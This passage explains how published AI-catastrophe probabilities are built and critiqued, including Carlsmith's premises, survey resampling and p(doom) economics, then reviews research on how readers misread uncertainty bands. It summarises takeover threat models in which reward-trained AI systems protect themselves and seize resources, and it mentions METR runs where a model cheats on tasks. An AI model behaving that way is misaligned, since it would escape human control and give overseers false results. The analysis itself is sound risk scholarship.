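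This band is narrow because it compares averages, and individual answers varied far more. The experts are also part of the larger group, so the gap is smaller than the one between experts and everyone else. Bates points out that people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to study it, so the experts' higher figure may not reflect better knowledge.

### How many steps to use

Carlsmith warns that the estimate may depend on the number of premises. People are reluctant to call anything very likely, so each extra premise tends to lower the estimate. If someone split his argument more finely by adding four practically certain premises, but cautiously gave each of them 90%, the estimate would fall from 5.1% to 3.4% without any new reason to expect a good outcome. He cites the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

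People may also find it hard to assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate a later one. To estimate the probability of premise 5, a person has to picture a world in which developers have found safe systems much harder to build, companies have used unsafe ones anyway, and the damage has passed a trillion dollars. Someone who pictures today's world instead will probably give too low a number. The storage facility example required the same kind of estimate, because the analyst needed the probability that the second safeguard would fail in a fire in which the first had already failed.

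The survey gives some evidence that the number of steps matters. When Bates asked respondents directly for the overall probability, the average was 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the steps. Among the experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Either bias would produce a gap in this direction. But a direct question also lets people count routes that the six steps leave out, so the gap doesn't show that the lower figure is wrong.

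As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, which he again rounds to about 5%. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he was trying to keep his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in six premises. The results are also slightly inconsistent. The shorter version drops the requirement for strong incentives, so it covers everything in the longer version and a little more, and its probability should be at least the longer version's 5.1%. Half a percentage point hardly matters for an estimate this rough, but the error shows how hard it is to keep even one's own numbers coherent.

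A modeller can also list what has to go right for humanity to avoid catastrophe. If six things must all go well and a cautious person gives each a 90% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 47%. Reluctance to go above 90% raises the risk estimate here, whereas it lowers the estimate when the premises describe a disaster. Some events do require many conditions, so a long list isn't necessarily a mistake, but the analyst has to establish that each condition is necessary.

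Carlsmith responds to the worry about long arguments by pointing out that short ones can hide their assumptions. A person who gives a single probability of catastrophe may never have considered whether people would respond to early accidents. Separate probabilities also help people see where they disagree. If the two groups in the survey had only their totals of 18.7% and 29.6% to compare, they might have argued about whether safe AI is possible, even though they mostly agreed about that.

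### Mixing people's answers

The title of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* refers to a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations. Bates borrowed their method. He had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each of the six questions, multiply the six answers together, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and around one in twenty was 50% or higher.

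The results are lopsided because a low answer changes a product more than a high one does. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% lowers the result to 0.8%, while changing it to 100% raises the result only to 7.8%. A single optimistic answer can therefore bring the estimate close to zero, and no pessimistic answer to another question can offset it.

Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, less than a tenth of the 18.7% he got by multiplying the averages. He concluded that people concerned about AI had been overestimating the risk. The two figures differ because he used several kinds of average, not because he used random draws. When draws are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages.

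The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. Bates converted each of the 5,000 probabilities into odds, averaged these on a logarithmic scale and converted the answer back into a probability. This method gives low probabilities a lot of influence. For probabilities of 1% and 50%, it gives about 9%, while the ordinary average is 25.5%. The ordinary average of his 5,000 probabilities was 9.7%.

The 18.7% also comes from geometric means of odds, here one for each question, and the most confident high answers had a lot of influence on them. Multiplying the ordinary averages for the six questions gives 9.7%, the same as the ordinary average after sampling. The ordinary average is the relevant one for deciding how much to spend on prevention, as it was for the storage facility's owner. If the distribution is right, the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, with a small chance that it is very high.

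A few extreme answers also had a large effect. When Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The estimate depends on 42 volunteers, some of whom had probably not thought much about every step.

### Opinions are not possible worlds

Bates treats each of the 5,000 results as a world we might be living in. But each result mixes different people's opinions and may not match what any of them believes. Suppose one expert answers 20% to all six questions and another answers 90%. The first thinks the risk is less than 1 in 10,000, and the second thinks it is 53%. Drawing each answer at random from one expert or the other can produce 64 combinations, 62 of which match neither expert's answers.

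Averaging the experts' own totals gives 27%, while averaging the 64 mixtures gives 2.8%. Averaging the mixtures makes sense only if being right about one step is unrelated to being right about another. More often, the experts will disagree for a general reason, such as how far they trust governments to react in time. Evidence that the pessimist was right about one step should then increase confidence in that expert's other answers.

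The survey shows the same effect on a smaller scale. The average risk was about 17% when Bates kept each respondent's six answers together, but just under 10% when he mixed answers from different respondents. Taking all the inputs for each draw from one expert, as Murray and colleagues do, avoids most of this problem. Even then, the distribution shows only how much people disagree. If they all gave the same answers, it would have no width, however unsure they were.

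The distinction between opinions and possible worlds matters for judging what research could reveal. Suppose alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the risk is 1% if it is easy and 49% if it is hard. Finding out which is true would help a government greatly in deciding how much to spend. Now suppose instead that the risk is 25% however hard alignment is. People with either view would put the overall risk at 25%, so a survey that collects only that estimate can't distinguish between them. To sample possible worlds, the analyst would have to ask what unknown fact makes the risk high or low, how likely each possibility is, and what the risk would be in each case.

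### Adding time to the model

People have worked more on changing Carlsmith's probabilities than on changing his steps. Bates searched online forums for models that gave a probability for each step towards an AI catastrophe, and found Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it. The reviewers supplied their own probabilities but did not significantly revise the steps.

Bates later tried a different structure, in which the outcome depends on which of three events happens first: AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, researchers solve alignment so completely that this danger disappears, or something unrelated, such as a nuclear war, destroys or permanently curtails civilisation. He took most of the dates from his survey and kept the probabilities of the steps at their averages, so that the change in the result would come from the new structure. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control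 AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

The typical respondent expected a catastrophe, if one came at all, in the mid-2050s and a solution to alignment in 2060. If a model uses only those two dates, the solution always arrives too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected the solution first, so it sometimes arrives in time when the model draws dates from the whole survey. Moving the date of invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk in Bates's model.

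The lower figure is not necessarily better, because part of the reduction comes from other disasters happening first. The model also assumes that researchers solve alignment in one step and that every developer then uses the solution. If the method were expensive, a careless company might ignore it, and the danger would continue after alignment was solved.

The storage facility can have the same kind of structural uncertainty. Its thirty-year estimate assumes that the facility operates throughout the period. Suppose instead that it has a 5% chance of closing in any year, and that closing ends the danger. With c for the closure rate and h for the hazard rate, the chance that a release comes before closure is:

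h / (h + c)

With c at 0.05, the central estimate is 5.7%, and the band runs from 0.4% to 47%. The thirty-year calculation gave 8.6%, with a band from 0.6% to 74%. Both use the same values for the three original inputs, f, p1 and p2. Refining those inputs would not have revealed the difference, because it depends on whether the facility will stay open.

### Routes outside the sequence

Economists have started to use such probabilities to ask how much society should spend on AI safety. The informal name for the probability that AI destroys humanity is "p(doom)", which usually refers to human extinction this century. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and gives two reasons why it might take control.

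One reason is economic. Companies hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster, and those that keep humans in charge lose business to competitors. People could give up most of their power this way without any AI system seeking it by force or causing a trillion dollars of damage. Premise 4 of Carlsmith's argument would then be false, so his calculation excludes this route even if the outcome is just as bad.

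The other reason is closer to Carlsmith's argument. Growiec and Prettner expect that developers will train AI systems to maximise rewards, and that these systems will try to protect themselves and acquire resources because both help with almost any goal. Carlsmith thinks smaller failures may lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements, and gives humanity a 60% chance of keeping control even after a trillion dollars of damage. But Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be irreversible and think developers must get alignment right at the first critical attempt.

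This disagreement makes a large difference to Carlsmith's estimate. If nobody could reverse the process once it had caused that much damage, premise 5 would be certain and the estimate would rise to 12.8%. If early warnings also failed to prevent the damage, premise 4 would be certain and the estimate would be 19.8%.

The date when advanced AI arrives matters less to Carlsmith's total. Growiec and Prettner list forecasts and models that put its arrival between 2027 and 2047. Their definition of advanced AI differs slightly from Carlsmith's, but someone who found those dates convincing would probably raise the probability of premise 1 above 65%. Raising it to 100% would add less than three percentage points to his total if the probabilities of the other premises stayed the same. Those may change too, because an earlier arrival leaves less time to make the systems safe.

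Growiec and Prettner leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and acknowledge that the total risk is therefore higher than their estimate. Murray and colleagues cover misuse, but they estimate the expected harm from particular scenarios such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, which can't simply be added to a probability of human extinction.

If two routes lead to the same catastrophe and are independent, the chance that at least one leads there is:

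1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Adding an economic route with a probability of 3% to Carlsmith's estimate of 5.1% gives 8.0%. On the pessimistic side, adding a 20% route to 40% gives 52%. The 3% and 20% are invented, but leaving the route out is the same as setting its probability to zero, which few people would defend.

Growiec and Prettner find that, for many parameter values, even a low probability of AI catastrophe justifies a lot of spending on safety. If they assume that the benefits of growing wealth have no upper limit, the expected gains from developing the AI can outweigh the risk of extinction, but reducing that risk is still worth a great deal. Two people who disagree about whether that limit exists could therefore both support heavy spending on safety but disagree about whether to develop the AI at all.

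### When a scoring rule matters more than the interval

Measurements of AI systems involve structural choices too. METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. In a June 2026 post about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. It also gave figures of 71 hours and more than 270 hours, based on different ways of counting cheating.

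The top of the interval is eight times the bottom, while the highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest. The two higher estimates both lie above the interval. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" would reasonably think 71 hours was very unlikely, even though another way of scoring cheating produces that estimate. The interval describes the uncertainty that remains after METR has chosen a scoring rule. Testing the model on more tasks might narrow it, but wouldn't show which rule is right.

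How to count runs in which the model completes the task by cheating depends on the purpose. An employer who wants honest work would count them as failures, but an assessor who wants to know what the model could achieve by any means might count some of them as successes.

In either case, the horizon measures capability, not risk. An assessor using Carlsmith's calculation might take a longer horizon as evidence for premise 1, but would still have to judge how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could contain an unsafe one. A horizon 24 times longer would not justify multiplying the risk by 24.

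### Questions for an assessor

Someone checking a published AI risk estimate can start with the event it describes. Carlsmith's 5.1% and the survey's 18.7% look further apart than they are, because the survey assumes that AGI will exist. On the assumption that his premise 1 is true, Carlsmith's figure is 7.9%. It still covers only the period to 2070, while the survey has no deadline. Once the events match as closely as possible, a few questions are likely to reveal more than another round of adjustments to the inputs:

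1. Could the catastrophe still happen if one of the steps didn't? The assessor can suppose that each premise in turn is false and look for another route. Carlsmith did this and found several. People might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, and systems that don't meet his definition might seek power as well. This is why he calls his estimate a lower bound.

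2. Does each probability refer to one AI system or to all of them? His premises concern the combined effect of every system in use. If each of 100 systems independently had a 1% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one such failure would be 63%. An expert who pictured a single system would give a much lower answer to the same question.

3. Can one step change another after it has happened? A serious accident might lead governments to impose controls and reduce the later risk. It might also show that existing controls don't work. A single probability for each step has to average over these cases, so the assessor should ask the experts which of them they had in mind.

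4. What could interrupt the sequence, and when? If a solution to alignment or an international ban could arrive first, the model needs dates as well as probabilities. An estimate with no deadline also needs a reason why the danger ever ends.

5. Does the answer survive a different division into steps? The same experts can estimate the total directly, then with three steps, then by listing what has to go right. If the answers disagree, the assessor can ask the experts to explain the difference before choosing one.

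If two structures remain plausible, the assessor can run the optimistic and pessimistic inputs through each and report both bands. Combining them into one wide band would hide whether people disagree about the numbers or about how the catastrophe would happen. To average them, the assessor would have to judge how likely each structure is to be right and state that judgment as another input.

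## Drawing a band that readers will not misread

People who see a shaded band on a chart bring their own ideas of what it means. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, interviewed three experts who regularly work with several climate models or similar forecasts. One observed that people who see a number with an uncertainty range around it often can't tell whether the range is "the full range of results" or "some statistical summary".

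Most experiments on such misreadings use confidence intervals or weather forecasts, where the range has a probability attached. A few use ranges without one, and these are a better guide to how people will read a band set by optimistic and pessimistic assumptions.

### What people put inside a range

In *At Home on the Range?*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) ran three studies of how people picture the values inside a numerical range. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) describe the main result in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority. Among people who saw only the two ends of a range, about half assumed that every value was equally likely, and about half assumed that the middle values were more likely.

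Both assumptions would mislead a neighbour of the storage facility who knew only that the thirty-year risk was between 0.6% and 74%. Treating every value as equally likely would give a 94% chance that the risk exceeds the 5% limit. A bell curve with 95% of its area inside the band would give about 96%. The independent lognormal distributions used earlier for the inputs give only 67%, because they place much of the probability near the bottom of the band.

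More people in Dieckmann and colleagues' studies imagined a bell curve when the range came with a best estimate. A simple drawing of the range reduced the differences between people. People answered similarly whether the range described an outcome or a probability, so the result should also apply to a band of risks.

The evidence is less clear on which readers will make which assumption. Dieckmann and colleagues found that people who were good with numbers were more likely to imagine a bell curve, but *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* reports that such people were more likely to assume the probability was spread evenly. In two studies in *Seeing What You Want to See*, people's motives and worldviews also affected how they interpreted an ambiguous range, even after the researchers allowed for numeracy and intelligence. The effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct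 interpretation clear. For a band of assumptions, the correct interpretation is that the chart shows no probabilities, which readers may find harder to accept than a picture of a distribution.

In their first experiment, Zou and colleagues tested line charts on 480 people, using projections from 22 climate models. Some charts showed a median line inside a shaded 95% interval, with or without a darker 50% interval. Others showed all 22 projections as separate lines, or nine of them. The researchers also altered the projections so that they were evenly spread, bunched in the middle or split into two clusters. People recognised the pattern better from the separate lines. With shading, they were more likely to assume that the projections bunched in the middle, and they thought the range of plausible outcomes was narrower.

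The charts in this experiment come fairly close to showing a band of assumptions, because climate models differ in what they assume and aren't random samples. But every shaded chart also had a median line, so the experiment can't show whether the shading or the line led people to infer a bell curve.

### The pull of the highest figure

*Public Response to Uncertainty in Environmental Risk Estimates* (Johnson and Slovic, 2003) summarises surveys of 949 volunteers in Oregon and 213 people living within a mile of a factory in New Jersey. The respondents read invented news stories about pollution. A typical story put the added cancer risk at one in a million, but said the true figure could be as low as one in ten million or as high as one in 100,000. It gave no probability for the range.

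About half of the Oregon respondents said they would believe the highest number was correct. But when the researchers asked them to estimate the community's risk, only 14% put it at or above the top of the range, so whether people favor the highest figure seems to depend on the question. Half agreed that the government announces an environmental issue only when the risk is high, which would make the top figure a reasonable guess. In New Jersey, 32% thought that industry experts had given a range to deceive people, usually by making the risk seem lower.

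The Oregon volunteers had a median age of 20 and answered in the early 1990s, and all the stories were about pollution reported by a government or a company. An owner who commissioned a risk estimate might read it with less suspicion than the neighbours do. Still, a neighbour who takes the top figure would believe the storage facility's risk is 74%, when the best guesses give 8.6%.

Adding a low figure may not reassure such readers. Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein (2021), in *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification*, expected it to. They told some German students that the fields around power lines might account for 2,400 cases of childhood leukaemia worldwide, and others that the number was between 100 and 2,400. The two groups gave similar ratings for the size of the risk, the fear it might cause and the competence of the assessors. Both groups may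 have looked mainly at the 2,400, though the ratings may have been too coarse to pick up a small difference.

The wording of a headline can also draw readers toward one edge of the band. Teigen notes that "more than 100 people" suggests a crowd, while "less than 200" suggests a shortfall, although both could describe the same event. "A risk of up to 74%" and "a risk that could be as low as 0.6%" are both true of the storage facility, but each makes it easy to forget the other edge. Johnson and Slovic also found that people doubted a range that started at zero. On a chart with a linear axis, the storage facility's optimistic curve lies almost on the zero line for thirty years, so its label should give the actual value.

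### Hurricane cones and the edges of bands

The US National Hurricane Center publishes a map with a white cone that widens from a storm's current position. Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida*, explain how forecasters made it in 2004, when four named storms struck the state. They drew a circle around each forecast position, with a radius equal to the average error of such forecasts over the previous ten years, and joined the circles. The centre of a storm stayed inside the cone about two-thirds of the time. Because the errors were averaged across all storms, every hurricane in a given year had the same cone, whatever its size or strength.

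Many people read the cone as a picture of the storm itself. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, analyzed responses from 179 students who saw either the cone or a set of separate possible tracks. Of those who saw the cone, 70% said the display showed the hurricane getting larger over time, compared with 39% of those who saw the tracks. The correct reading is that forecasters become less certain about the path, but only 39% of the cone group said the display showed this, compared with 53% of the track group.

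This finding may not carry over fully to a line chart. Width on a map normally represents physical distance, so readers naturally see a widening shape as a growing storm, whereas height on the storage facility's chart represents probability. The equivalent mistake would be to think that the widening band shows releases getting bigger. None of these experiments tested for that mistake, but the analyst can rule it out with one sentence in the caption.

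People also treat the edge of a cone as a boundary between danger and safety. In *Dynamic Ensembles versus Cones of Uncertainty*, Witt, Clegg and colleagues had 40 students decide whether to evacuate a town. Although the students were told that the cone contained only 67% of the predicted paths, they were much less willing to evacuate a town just outside the edge than one just inside. When the display instead showed 18 small squares moving along possible paths, willingness to evacuate declined more gradually.

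The position of a band's edge also matters in line charts. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) describes earlier studies in which people decided whether to switch off an electricity supply before high winds could start a fire. They were more cautious when the chart showed a 95% interval than a 50% interval for the same kind of forecast. Suppose the forecast is a bell curve centred on 40 miles per hour with a standard deviation of 6, and the danger starts at 50. The 50% interval reaches 44 and the 95% interval reaches 52, so only the 95% interval crosses the limit, although the chance of dangerous wind is about 5% in both charts.

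These experiments used intervals with stated probabilities, but the habit of checking whether an edge crosses a line doesn't depend on those probabilities. It could cause more trouble with a band set by optimistic and pessimistic assumptions, because the band's extreme edges will cross most limits. Readers may also mistake 74% for a maximum.

### Separate lines have their own problem

Padilla and colleagues then tested whether separate tracks mislead people in a different way. They showed 43 students a hurricane forecast with two oil rigs about 100 kilometres apart and asked which rig would suffer more damage. The rig nearer the centre of the forecast was always the better answer. Students chose the farther rig in 304 of 688 trials when a track passed through it, but in only 12 of 688 when a track passed through the nearer rig. The bias remained in a repeat of the experiment in which 35 students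 could also answer that the damage would be equal.

The tracks were only a sample of possible paths, so a rig in a gap between two tracks was no safer than its neighbours. Moving paths also had a drawback. In Witt and colleagues' experiment, the students evacuated towns at the centre of the forecast 94% of the time with the cone, but only 72% with the moving squares. A lower rate makes some sense, since any one town may well escape, but an emergency manager might not welcome it.

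Many lines pose a further problem for a band of assumptions, because readers will take a crowded area as more likely. Suppose an analyst draws a curve for every combination of the low, best-guess and high values of the storage facility's three inputs. That makes 27 curves, and 18 of them are above 5% at year thirty. A reader could easily conclude that the risk has a 67% chance of exceeding the limit. If the analyst also tried a value of 0.06 for p2, there would be 36 curves with 21 above the limit, or 58%. The edges of the band would stay where they were, and nobody would have learned anything about the facility. (The 67% matches the lognormal figure given earlier only by coincidence.)

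Drawing a few individual trajectories over a band can also keep readers from mistaking its edge for a predicted course of events. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* describes forecasters who produced 152 weekly reports for governments and health committees. They usually showed shaded intervals for each day's cases and found it surprisingly useful for this purpose to add several randomly chosen trajectories, though they had no capacity to test the benefit formally. The same precaution makes sense for the facility that might be refurbished, because the edges of its band switch between scenarios.

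### Whether readers take in the words beside a chart

Text has to prevent much of the misreading. Fygenson and colleagues tested whether a short statement can influence people looking at a band. In three experiments, a total of 923 people saw a line chart of wind speed with a 50% interval and decided whether to switch off a circuit. They earned 5 cents for a correct decision, paid 2 cents each time they switched off the circuit, and lost 10 cents if they left it on and the wind passed 50 miles per hour.

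With these payments, if p is the chance of dangerous wind, leaving the power on earns an average of 5(1 − p) − 10p cents, and switching it off earns an average of 5p − 2 cents. The two are equal when p is 35%, so the best strategy was to switch the power off above that level and leave it on below it.

In the first experiment, a line of text under some charts gave the forecasters' confidence in the forecast as low or high. The text changed people's decisions, and several icons and changes to the band itself later had similar effects. Payments depended on outcomes that followed the plotted forecasts, so knowing the confidence level did not help people earn more. The experiment therefore shows that people notice such a statement and act on it, but not that they decide better. It suggests that a note such as "no probability claimed" would have some effect, though probably not the same one on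 everyone.

The note has to stay with the chart. Several Florida broadcasters redrew the hurricane cone in their own colours, and some removed its centre line because they thought it made the forecast look too certain. Written caveats are even easier to lose. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) describes an official review of the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. The review found that the dossier had not made the limits of the intelligence clear enough, although the original secret assessments had expressed them. An analyst can reduce the danger by printing the most important warning inside the plot, so that anyone who copies the picture also copies the warning.

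### From fan charts to scenarios at the Bank of England

The best-known example of graded shading is the fan chart, which the Bank of England used for its inflation forecasts from 1996. The colour fades from the centre outwards. In later versions, the darkest strip was meant to contain inflation on 30 occasions out of 100. Each pair of lighter strips, one above and one below, accounted for another 30, so the whole fan covered 90 and the other 10 fell outside it. The Bank's policymakers based the fan's width largely on past forecast errors, then adjusted its width and tilt by judgment.

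Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and recommended dropping its fan charts. He thought they had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly, and attracted little public attention. He wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios alongside its central forecast. A fan chart shows that inflation might be two percentage points higher than expected, but not what would cause this or how interest rates would respond.

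In May 2025 the Bank set out two such scenarios. In one, uncertainty made people and companies spend less, and inflation was lower than in the main forecast. In the other, wages and prices pushed each other up for longer and the economy's capacity to produce was weaker, so inflation was higher. Someone who disagreed with the Bank could now say which assumption they rejected.

Schneider objected that people who are given climate scenarios without probabilities will make up their own. The experiments on ranges support him, since readers filled in the missing probabilities in different ways, partly according to what they wanted to believe. A homeowner hoping for lower interest rates could easily settle on the scenario with low inflation. Scenarios without probabilities are also harder to check afterwards than a fan, because they don't imply how many outcomes should fall outside their range.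 If a fan covers 90%, about 4 of 40 quarterly outcomes should fall outside it, although inflation in neighbouring quarters is too closely related for this to be a strict test.

Inflation will almost certainly not follow either scenario exactly, so attaching a probability to each wouldn't quite solve the problem. A central bank could instead give the probability of a broader event, such as inflation above 3% in two years' time, and use the scenarios to explain how it might happen. The storage facility's analyst can do the same only after choosing distributions for the inputs. Without them, the evidence supports only labelled scenarios.

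### Choosing the shading and the lines

| Design | What readers may infer | Use for a band of assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Flat shading | All values are equally likely, or the middle is likelier | Suitable with a printed statement that it shows no probabilities |
| Graded shading | Darker values are likelier | Unsuitable, because the analyst has no probabilities to grade |
| Labelled scenario lines | Each line is a possible case, and one may become a favourite | Suitable for showing which assumptions lead to which risk |
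| Many sample lines | Crowded areas are likelier | Suitable only if the lines come from a stated distribution |
| Central line | Values near the line are likelier | Suitable if the label says that it uses the best guesses |
| No central line | The answer is the midpoint or the highest figure | Suitable when nobody can defend a best guess |

Whether to draw a central line is the hardest of these choices. Without one, readers have one less reason to imagine a bell curve, but they may fall back on the midpoint, 37%, which is far above any single number the analyst would defend. The analyst has usable best guesses for the storage facility, so including the line is better. Drawing it at the same thickness as a few other labelled lines makes it look less like a forecast.

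The analyst could also make some lines thicker or darker than others. In Zou and colleagues' second experiment, with 900 people and nine lines, such differences did not spoil people's sense of how the projections were distributed. But people perceived a narrower range when some lines were faint, so fading the extreme scenarios would partly defeat the band's purpose of showing the range.

A sharp edge with a label such as "highest values considered" shows exactly where a band of assumptions ends and gives readers a reason not to treat that edge as a limit on the risk. The analyst knows the edge's location precisely because it follows from the input values. A blurred edge signals that the boundary should not be treated as exact, but Fygenson and colleagues warn that blurred or dashed lines can make it hard to see where an edge lies.

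Shading with a few lines is a compromise between the two kinds of display. Fygenson and colleagues cite research in which people trusted summary charts more than charts with several forecasts. That trust is misplaced if people have imagined the distribution they are trusting, but a chart also doesn't help if nobody uses it.

### The storage facility's band, redrawn

The horizontal axis of the new chart runs from year 0 to year 30. The vertical axis runs from 0% to 100% in equal steps, because the neighbours will want to compare percentages. Five curves start at zero and rise to the right. The lowest and highest form the edges of the band, and a single pale colour fills the space between them. The middle curve uses the best guesses. The other two use the values that the engineers and the inspectors gave in the earlier example, so the chart shows the opinions of real groups as well as the extremes.

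Each curve has a label at its right-hand end:

- Highest values considered: 74%
- Inspectors' values: 19%
- Best guesses: 8.6%
- Engineers' values: 3.7%
- Lowest values considered: 0.6%

A thin horizontal line marks the owner's 5% limit. Inside the shaded region, the analyst prints "Range of assumptions. Shading does not show probability." The caption reads:

> The figure shows the chance of at least one release by each year, under different assumptions. A release means at least one kilogram of stored material leaves the building. The lower edge assumes 0.04 triggering events a year, a 10% chance that the first safeguard fails, and a 5% chance that the second fails once the first has failed. The upper edge assumes 0.25 events a year and failure chances of 40% and 45%. These are the lowest and highest values that anyone we consulted would seriously defend. The best guesses are 0.10 events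 a year and failure chances of 20% and 15%. We did not estimate how likely the true chance is to lie inside the shaded region, and it could lie outside. The curves rise because more years give more opportunities for a release, not because releases get larger. Most of the disagreement is about the second safeguard. If its chance of failing were known to be 15%, the range at year 30 would be 1.8% to 36%. The calculation assumes that the facility stays open, that conditions don't change over the thirty years, and that every release starts with a triggering event and the failure of both safeguards.

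That is long for a caption, and a newspaper won't print it. Hart and colleagues give separate advice for three levels of the food authority's audience, from general readers to technical ones. A one-sentence version for general readers could be: "Our best guesses put the chance of a release within thirty years at about 9%, but experts disagree so much about the safeguards that it could be below 1% or above 70%." This gives both edges and the source of the disagreement. The technical version can add the elicitation records and a table of results by year.

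### A checklist for the finished chart

1. Input values at each edge. Another person should be able to recalculate both edges from the caption. If the edges switch between scenarios, the caption says when they switch and why.

2. The meaning of "low" and "high". The caption says which definition the analyst used and lists any inputs that depart from it.

3. Coverage. If the analyst has calculated the probability that the true value lies inside the band, the caption gives it together with the distributions and correlations behind it. Otherwise it states that the band has no probability attached. Leaving the matter open invites readers to assume 90% or 95%, since so many published bands use those levels.

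4. Axis scale. The label names the event, the period and the unit, and tells readers if the axis is logarithmic or shows log-odds. A curve that looks as if it touches zero needs a number beside it.

5. The main driver of the width. The caption names the input that matters most and shows how the band would change if that input were known. When two inputs matter about equally, it names both.

6. Omitted structure. The caption lists the most important routes and changes that the model leaves out. If a second structure is plausible, its band gets its own chart on the same scale.

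Readers can misread even a chart that passes every item. Broad and colleagues recommend testing hurricane graphics rigorously before the public sees them. The weather service collected 962 comments on the cone and two possible replacements, but only after the 2004 season. The storage facility's analyst can show a draft to a few neighbours and ask them which value is most likely, whether the true chance could be above the shaded region, and why the region gets wider. If several answer the first question with 37% or 74%, the chart needs more work.
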